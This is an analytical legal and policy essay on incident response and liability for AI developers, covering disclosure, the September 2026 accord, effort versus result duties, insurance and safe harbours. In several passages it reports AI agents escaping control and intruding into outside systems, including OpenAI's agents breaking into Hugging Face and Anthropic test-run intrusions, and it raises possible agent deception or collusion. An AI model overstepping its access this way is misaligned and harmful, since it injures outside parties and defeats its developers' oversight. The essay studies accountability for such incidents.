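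Coordinated vulnerability disclosure would need changes to work for flaws in AI models. A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards may work on several developers' models, so a coordinator would be useful. But the developers may manage only a partial fix. Publishing the flaw after 90 days could then give attackers a working method while users had no patch to install.

### What exists for AI in late 2026

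In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws, threats such as unauthorised access to a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. In a survey of developers current to November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how the members used the agreement. It also found no public evidence that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, systematically shared such information with other developers.

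Companies also have their own response plans. OpenAI told the Institute that it had formal plans with escalation thresholds, named response leads and on-call staff. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave answers that outsiders could check more easily. It said it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, had held a live emergency drill in the past year, and had a named incident commander and round-the-clock contacts with government agencies.

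Governments have set up institutes to test advanced models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Participants in a closed meeting of experts noted that these institutes advise but cannot enforce, according to *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a report by the nonprofit The Future Society. Regulators that can enforce often lack technical knowledge. The EU's AI Office is a partial exception, because it can both evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers.

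American cyber agencies have also begun to prepare. In January 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI-related cyber incidents. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre for AI, modelled on the information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) that banks, power companies and other industries use to share warnings about attacks.

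In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. According to the blog post *Artificial intelligence policy* (2026), the order also gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. Because the clearinghouse focuses on cybersecurity, it is unclear whether it would handle a dangerous malfunction that involved no attack. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met the leading developers in August to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models, but the government kept its rulebook private. Companies that have not seen the rulebook cannot follow any response procedure in it, and smaller developers are the least likely to have seen it.

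### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls on their models during training and deployment
- an internal team to check that the controls work
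- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the others

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes some parts of the accord that apply to incidents. Companies should have processes to ensure that "any issues are promptly identified and resolved". The internal team and the board committee must both ensure that problems are "remediated". The controls should also ensure that a company's models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

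The companies' promise is closer to an effort duty. Taken literally, "resolved" and "remediated" describe results, but the companies promise to put processes and controls in place with those aims. The four layers set no deadline and do not require a report to a public authority or help for an outside victim. If the accord had applied in July 2026, OpenAI could have complied with it after the intrusion without contacting Hugging Face.

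Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

The accord could still influence a negligence case, as other voluntary standards can. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could eventually cover incident response.

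The government may add something more concrete. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

### Proposals for closing the gaps

The Future Society's report draws on a session in London in December 2025 with 36 experts from 12 countries. The participants thought that many organisations had response plans but had not practised them or mapped which teams and companies depended on one another. They suggested emergency powers with explicit thresholds for activating them, regular exercises, ISAC-style intermediaries and a way for employees to raise concerns outside the management hierarchy.

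These ideas gained notable support in discussion, but they were not a consensus or the findings of a study. The July incident nevertheless supports two of them. OpenAI had a plan, but information still got stuck between teams, a problem that a realistic exercise might have revealed. A separate route for raising concerns might also have brought the May sighting to the attention of someone with the authority to act on it.

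Even a well-rehearsed response can begin only after somebody recognises the incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tests them on ten cases. Five cases qualified for escalation and two for a lower-level alert, while three were discarded.

The researchers used the exercise to identify four weaknesses in existing rules:

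- Rules that wait for proof of harm, as the AI Act's do, can leave too little time to act. Countries must report a case of smallpox to the World Health Organization at once, however few people are ill.
- Rules that assess each incident separately miss harm that accumulates. At its peak, xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, and any one of them might look minor beside a threshold for serious incidents. EU financial firms, by contrast, must combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause.
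- Some thresholds are too vague for a developer to test against its own data, while others are so high that they miss moderately severe incidents.
- Some harms have no clear beginning or end, such as the psychological effects of chatbots on vulnerable users. For these, the researchers propose watching for an abnormal change in the rate or severity of harm, as banks do with fraud losses.

Gomez and colleagues chose the cases and judged the outcomes themselves, so the study cannot show how often real laws would miss an incident. Their own criteria also excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. However, the argument about proof of harm rests on the wording of the laws, not on those judgements. Their criteria would require escalation of any loss of developer control, even if nobody had been hurt. If that included agents taking over an internal service, OpenAI would have had to alert outsiders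 on 5 July, six days before the intrusion into Hugging Face began.

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields to rank possible work on AI security. Sharing information about incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Coordinated response playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. This suggests the experts saw playbooks as a cheap improvement rather than a solution to the largest problems.

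These rankings record expert opinion and do not measure what works. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI laboratories, and they disclosed that the company could profit from some of the recommendations. This conflict of interest matters more for the proposals on testing and auditing than for those on playbooks.

METR's proposal covers what happens after the emergency. AI companies would log every incident in which agents misbehave and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask whether the agents had deceived people or colluded, whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. They would also assess whether the developer's planned fixes dealt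 with the causes.

Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough inquiries, they might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether its behaviour changed. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts sooner. Like the staged reports under NIS2, this makes sense because some facts are needed before the full analysis is finished.

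OpenAI placed limits on its outside researchers, which is good evidence that such access will not come automatically. METR has an interest in its own proposal because it is one of the few organisations that could do the investigations. But the proposal does not require the investigator to be METR, and a law could let a public authority choose the investigators.

### What coordination adds to a legal duty

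One benefit is earlier detection. An intermediary that had received evidence from both OpenAI and Hugging Face might have linked the July intrusion to OpenAI's agents several days sooner. That would have been too late to prevent the intrusion, but an alert from OpenAI on 5 July might have prevented it if the alert had led other companies to watch for the agents.

Coordination can also give someone the authority to decide. The unified command for American oil spills gives a federal official the final decision, whereas the EU's cyber networks only advise and leave decisions to governments. An AI incident may need an official with that authority, because the developer's commercial interest in keeping a model running can conflict with the safety of people outside the company.

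Outside help matters most for smaller companies. A start-up cannot keep a team of forensic specialists on standby for a rare emergency, but a shared reserve could supply one. Access to such a reserve would also raise the standard that a law could reasonably set. A developer that lacked the skills to contain an incident and did not ask for available help would have a weak claim to have made its best efforts.

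Finally, an agreed playbook gives courts a benchmark. To decide whether a developer responded competently, a judge could compare its conduct with the playbook and with its performance in exercises. This would make "reasonable care" less vague, provided that regulators or independent experts contributed to the playbook.

### Risks and safeguards

When several bodies share a response, each can assume that another is dealing with the problem or blame another afterwards. The Cyber Solidarity Act guards against this by requiring authorities to act themselves before borrowing responders. A law on AI incidents could similarly state that taking part in a joint response does not release developers from their own duties. It should also name the person who makes the final decision, since a committee is hard to hold responsible.

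Shared information can leak, which would help attackers if it described an unpatched flaw. A company may also fear that competitors or claimants will use its candid account against it. The EU's cyber bodies use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels showing how widely information may be shared, from red (named recipients only) to clear (anyone). The Blueprint describes such protocols as informal agreements, so they depend on trust. The Cyber Solidarity Act legally requires those who request or provide help from the reserve to use and share information only as far as necessary for their tasks.

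Competition law is a more immediate problem for AI developers. Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings planned under the September accord could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued companies over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The Future Society's report recommends a safe harbour that would protect companies that share incident details, near misses and remedies. A 2015 American law similarly protects the sharing of cyber threat information, but Congress gave it an expiry date and let it lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025. A safe harbour for AI should be narrow. It should cover telling a competitor how an agent escaped, which serves public safety, but not agreeing on prices. A joint decision to delay a product needs closer scrutiny than either.

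Coordination also takes time. Hugging Face's forensic analysis found that the agents carried out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. If Hugging Face's government had asked for help through a system like the EU reserve when the intrusion began, the reply could lawfully have come two days later, half a day before the intrusion ended. A developer therefore has to be able to stop its own system without waiting for others, and the law should let it consult them afterwards. Joint decisions are more useful for less urgent questions, such as whether the developer may safely restart the system.

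## Arguments for and against requiring a result from AI developers

The older regimes all combine duties of effort with duties of result, but scholars who write about AI disagree about how far a developer's efforts should protect it. They argue mostly about compensation, with some wanting a developer to pay only if it was negligent, meaning careless, and others wanting strict liability. Strict liability differs from a duty of result, but trying hard is no defence under either, so most of the arguments apply to both.

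### The case for effort duties

One argument against requiring a result is that a developer may not know how to achieve it. Strict liability is supposed to make the party with the most knowledge use it to prevent harm. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, points out that this fails if developers do not know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost. Strict liability then works only as a deterrent penalty. Choi accepts that people who think AI is not ready for public release should still prefer strict liability, so the disagreement is partly about whether discouraging frontier AI would be good or bad.

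Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, offers a qualified defence of negligence, based partly on AI's benefits to people who do not pay the developer for them. For example, a user might ask a model for computer code that is probably harmless but could help a criminal. A developer that had to pay for any misuse would have a strong reason to make the model refuse, even if most such requests were useful. Supporters of strict liability answer that governments can subsidise beneficial AI, but Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change how the developer wants its model to handle that request. This is a good argument about what to release, but it has little force against many duties after an incident, since nobody loses a useful product when a developer keeps its logs or reports on time.

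Duties that developers cannot meet may also encourage concealment. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to let anyone download a model or to offer it only through its own servers, where logs would record its use. If a criminal used a downloaded copy, the victims would struggle to prove which model was involved, which gives the developer a reason to prefer open release. Under negligence, the risk that a jury would find the open release careless gives it a reason to hesitate, but strict liability removes that reason because the developer would be liable whether or not it was careless.

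But duties of effort can encourage ignorance too. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) notes that a company that barely monitors its systems can plausibly deny knowing about a problem, while one that monitors them closely cannot and has to intervene. Ramakrishnan likewise accepts that any form of liability discourages companies from investigating their own risks. The danger of concealment is therefore a better argument for separate duties to monitor and report than for either standard of liability.

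Supporters of effort duties also say that a known standard guides conduct. According to Ramakrishnan, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that following best practice offers some protection against ruinous damages, which they could not say under strict liability. This argument assumes there is a best practice to follow. Choi sees some grounds for optimism, because there are few AI developers and they use similar methods. But he finds existing standards vague, and suggests judging developers like doctors, who meet their duty if they follow an established school of practice, even a minority one. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, reports and disputes legal scholar Kevin Frazier's view that AI's norms are too new for the law to rely on tort claims yet.

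### The case for result duties

Outsiders find it hard to judge how well a developer has tried. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that AI's complexity can make the facts so unclear that victims cannot prove negligence, even when it seems that the developer must have made a mistake. Ramakrishnan adds that victims may struggle to find an expert witness. Former employees of the leading laboratories founded many of the organisations that test AI models. They may still own shares in those laboratories, and they need the laboratories' cooperation to get access.

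He nevertheless thinks that courts don't need to understand a model's inner workings, because they can examine the company's policies, decisions and accident rates, as they do in cases about cars. That seems right for much of what happens after an incident. To judge OpenAI's response in July 2026, a court would mainly have to establish who saw which warning and what they did about it.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) answers the worry that a careless industry could set its own standard by citing the ruling on the tugs without radios. Choi's proposal to judge developers like doctors would give up much of that protection. Even under ordinary negligence, a court may be unable to name the precaution that an AI developer should have taken, as it could for the tug owners, who could have bought a radio. A duty to achieve a result would not require the court to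 name one.

Another argument for requiring a result is that, in fairness, whoever creates and controls a danger should pay for the harm it causes. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. People who do either must pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), the scholars Vladeck and Morgan also favour strict or product liability. Vladeck's reason is that advanced AI undermines the usual rules on liability for an agent's acts.

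Steven Shavell makes an economic version of this argument in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980). A careful driver who drives twice as far will cause more accidents, but liability under negligence law depends only on how carefully the person drove. Strict liability also gives drivers a reason to consider how much they drive. Ramakrishnan reports that Weil applies this to AI, arguing that negligence law cannot hold a developer liable for deciding to develop a system whose dangers no known precaution would remove.

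Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil. American courts have accepted that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. He thinks a developer that released a dangerous model and then said it could not have prevented the harm would risk punitive damages. He seems right about a single reckless release, but Weil's argument is stronger when the risk comes from the number of tests. Anthropic's intrusions came from a few of its many thousands of test runs, and a court would struggle to find that a careful company would have run only half as many.

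Regulators often enforce result duties less strictly than the wording suggests. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, studied data protection and financial rules that require companies to achieve stated outcomes. Regulators treat companies that follow official guidance more leniently, and they find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures that no management system could entirely prevent. The resulting standard is something like due diligence, which demands more than reasonable care but less than a guarantee. This makes duties that are impossible to meet less unfair, but it leaves companies dependent on the regulator's restraint.

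### When the company cannot pay

Liability gives a company less reason to be careful if the company cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects the two rules. In its model, *x* is the cost of the company's precautions, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, and *L* is the loss. The efficient level of care minimises *x* + *p(x)L*, the cost of precautions plus the expected loss.

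A company that can pay the full loss *L* will take efficient care under either strict liability or negligence. Strict liability makes it bear the whole expected loss, while under negligence it avoids liability by taking the care courts require, which Shavell assumes is the efficient level.

If the company's assets, *y*, are less than *L*, a risk-neutral company under strict liability minimises only *x* + *p(x)y*, so it takes too little care. Under negligence, the same company may still take efficient care, because doing so removes its liability rather than just making it less likely. If its assets are low enough, however, it will take too little care under both rules.

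Shavell reaches different results for how much of a risky activity companies undertake. A company with too few assets does too much of it under strict liability, because it does not expect to pay for all the harm. Under negligence, even a rich company may do too much, because it does not pay for accidents that happen despite due care.

For example, suppose an AI incident has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A $100 million response would cut that chance to 1% and the expected harm from $500 million to $100 million, so it is well worth making. But the developer has only $2.2 billion, so it could not pay for the full harm if it occurred.

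| Rule | Expected payment without the response | Expected payment with it | Saving | Does the firm respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $110 million | $22 million | $88 million | No |
| Negligence, if courts always detect a poor response | $110 million | $0 | $110 million | Yes |
| Negligence, if they detect it half the time | $55 million | $0 | $55 million | No |

The example assumes that:

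- the firm considers only its expected costs, not its reputation or the risk that its managers will go to prison
- it has no insurance and knows the cost, the probabilities and the size of the harm
- victims always sue and can prove that the firm caused the harm
- courts treat the $100 million response as exactly what due care requires, and never penalise a firm that made it
- paying for the response does not reduce the money available for victims

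The last assumption follows Shavell, who treated care as non-monetary to simplify the mathematics. If the $100 million came out of the firm's assets, the saving under strict liability would rise only to $89 million, so the firm still would not respond. The assumption can matter more in other cases. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reports that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money.

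Negligence also has only a narrow advantage over strict liability. If courts make no mistakes, the firm responds under negligence if it has more than $2 billion, and under strict liability if it has more than $2.5 billion. If courts detect only half of all poor responses, it needs more than $4 billion under negligence, so strict liability works better for firms with between $2.5 billion and $4 billion. The choice therefore depends on both how much the firm owns and how well courts can judge effort. A more demanding standard of care can also backfire. If courts applied something like Britain's gross disproportion test and required a $120 million response, this firm would rather risk paying the damages.

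For very large harms, requiring either best efforts or a guaranteed result may not be enough. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm. A $10 million safety programme would leave a 1% chance of disaster, and a $200 million programme a 0.1% chance. Even if courts always required the $200 million programme, a purely self-interested company would choose the cheaper one, which would cost it only $60 million, including $50 million in expected damages (a 1% chance of losing its $5 billion). Ramakrishnan, however, says negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the better programme.

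Ramakrishnan accepts that liability cannot give developers enough incentive to prevent harms on this scale. He also warns that a developer facing damages it cannot pay may take further risks, because only a large success could save it. A regulator therefore needs the power to stop dangerous work after an incident without waiting for a lawsuit.

### Prescribing steps, outcomes or plans

Regulators can act before anyone sues, but they have to decide what to require. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three options. A regulator can require specific steps, such as installing a particular device, outcomes, such as keeping pollution below a limit, or planning, in which each company analyses its own hazards and writes procedures to control them.

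Prescribing steps works best when companies are alike and their technology is stable, because the same instruction then suits all of them. Prescribing outcomes works best when the regulator can measure them easily. If companies differ and outcomes are hard to measure, there is a strong case for requiring companies to make their own plans, because they know their operations better than the regulator does.

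Coglianese and Lazer give food safety as one example. American inspectors used to check meat by sight and smell, which rarely reveals microbes. Since the 1990s, processors have had to identify the points in production where they can control a hazard, set a limit for each, and state what they will do if they exceed it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts works similarly.

These conditions favor different kinds of rules for different duties after an AI incident. A regulator can easily see whether a report arrived on time, so it can require that result. It can prescribe steps for preserving evidence, because copying the logs before altering a system makes sense for almost any developer. Requiring developers to plan suits investigation and lasting repairs, where methods vary between companies and change quickly.

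Requiring that no further incidents occur would be a poor way to test a repair, because six months without one might be due to luck or weak monitoring. Very general outcomes would also be poor tests. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) gives "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as a possible principle for regulation, but no inspector could measure whether a developer had achieved that.

But companies may not carry out the plans they write. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that makes companies plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but does not make them follow the plans or publish them. They warn that companies will probably not carry out expensive plans unless the regulator can ensure it. California's frontier AI law solves only part of this problem, because developers can write weak frameworks. Planning duties for AI would work better with the approval and drills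 that American law requires for oil spill plans.

### Incentives to report and repair

A developer may hesitate to fix a fault if victims can present the repair as an admission that the system was unsafe. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, if a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the victim cannot use that measure in American federal courts to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning.

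If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in federal court, it could not use the 30-minute rule to prove that OpenAI had been careless, because OpenAI adopted the rule after the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. It could, however, use the repair of 6 July, which came before the break-in.

The protection has several gaps:

- A court can admit the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes this. A developer that argued that it could have done nothing more would therefore risk losing the protection.
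- Many courts do not extend the rule to reports and investigations after an accident. OpenAI's statement that early signals should have led to an earlier response could be evidence against it.
- Some courts do not apply the rule to repairs that the government ordered, because the rule is meant to encourage voluntary ones. A law that made repairs compulsory could unintentionally remove the protection unless legislators addressed this.

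The rule may also have little effect on what large companies do. California has a similar rule, but in 1974 its Supreme Court refused to apply it to strict product liability, reasoning that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a dangerous product unimproved and risk many more lawsuits. An AI developer with millions of users has the same reason to make repairs.

Safe harbours go further by protecting companies or individuals that meet stated conditions. Ohio gives companies a defence to some claims over data breaches if their security programme follows a recognised standard. Utah has a similar law, but a company can lose the defence if it knew of a threat, did not act in reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. Utah's exception is a good model for AI, because a developer should not be able to rely on a well-written security programme if it ignored warnings that its agents were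 escaping.

American aviation uses a safe harbour to encourage reporting. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension, as long as the violation did not involve an accident or a crime. Britain's data protection regulator also takes self-reporting into account when deciding how to respond, according to Reed and colleagues. An AI law could similarly reduce fines for developers that report early and fully. It should not reduce the compensation they owe to victims, because victims would then bear the cost of encouraging developers to report.

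Ramakrishnan instead suggests that a developer that loses a lawsuit should owe extra damages unless it discovered and disclosed the incident, or at least took reasonable measures to do so. The two approaches can work together. Lower fines encourage developers to report incidents they have found, and extra damages give them a reason to look for incidents.

### Testing the middle positions

A legislature could keep a duty of best efforts but make the developer prove that it did enough. Ramakrishnan proposes a version of this for clear malfunctions, such as a model doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A jury could then infer negligence from the malfunction alone. Under a stronger form of the proposal, the jury would have to find for the victim unless the developer proved that it had been careful. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, courts also presume a defect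 in some cases that are hard to prove.

In the worked example, the firm responds under negligence only if courts detect more than about 91% of poor responses. Reversing the burden of proof could help courts reach that level, but some careful firms would then lose because they could not prove their care. If courts caught 95% of poor responses, the firm would still respond as long as courts wrongly penalised fewer than about one in five good responses. A burden that no firm could ever discharge would amount to strict liability, and this firm would again not respond.

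Mandatory insurance addresses the firm's lack of money. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that such insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe how careful their customers are. Suppose the firm had to insure against the full $10 billion under strict liability. A fair premium would be $500 million without a reliable commitment to make the response and $100 million with one. The firm would save $400 million in premiums by spending $100 million on the response.

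If the insurer could not tell the difference, it would charge the same premium either way, and the fully insured firm would have no financial reason to respond. Shavell found that in such cases it may be better to require companies to hold a minimum level of assets, although this excludes some whose activities would do more good than harm. Drills and outside audits would help insurers, as well as regulators, tell the difference. An insurer could also pay only if the developer reports promptly and calls in approved responders.

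*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophic AI accidents, with only the developer liable and the amount capped. Kierans and colleagues describe a similar cap for American nuclear accidents that matches the insurance available to the industry. A cap makes the risk easier to insure but can weaken the incentive to take care. If the law capped liability at $2.2 billion, even a developer with $100 billion would save only $88 million by making the response in the example.

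The most promising compromise is to require results only for acts the developer controls, such as disabling a named system or revoking stolen credentials. This largely answers Choi's objection, because developers know how to do these things. It is also easier for regulators to check whether a developer has done them than to judge its general diligence. The EU's AI Act already does something similar for organisations that use high-risk systems. Reed and colleagues interpret most of those organisations' duties as duties of care, but they interpret the duty to suspend a system when monitoring reveals a problem as absolute.

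A regulator can penalise a firm for failing to respond without waiting for harm. In the worked example, strict liability leaves the firm's incentive to respond only $12 million too small. If regulators detected half of all failures to respond, whether or not harm followed, a fine of about $26 million would close the gap. The firm could easily pay that fine, although it could not pay for the disaster.

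If a shutdown duty covered only systems on a developer's own servers, the developer could avoid it by letting people download the model and so giving up control of it. A law could address this by setting standards for the decision to release a model as well as the response to an incident. The developer would not have to recall every copy, but it would have to show that it had considered before the release that it might never be able to do so.
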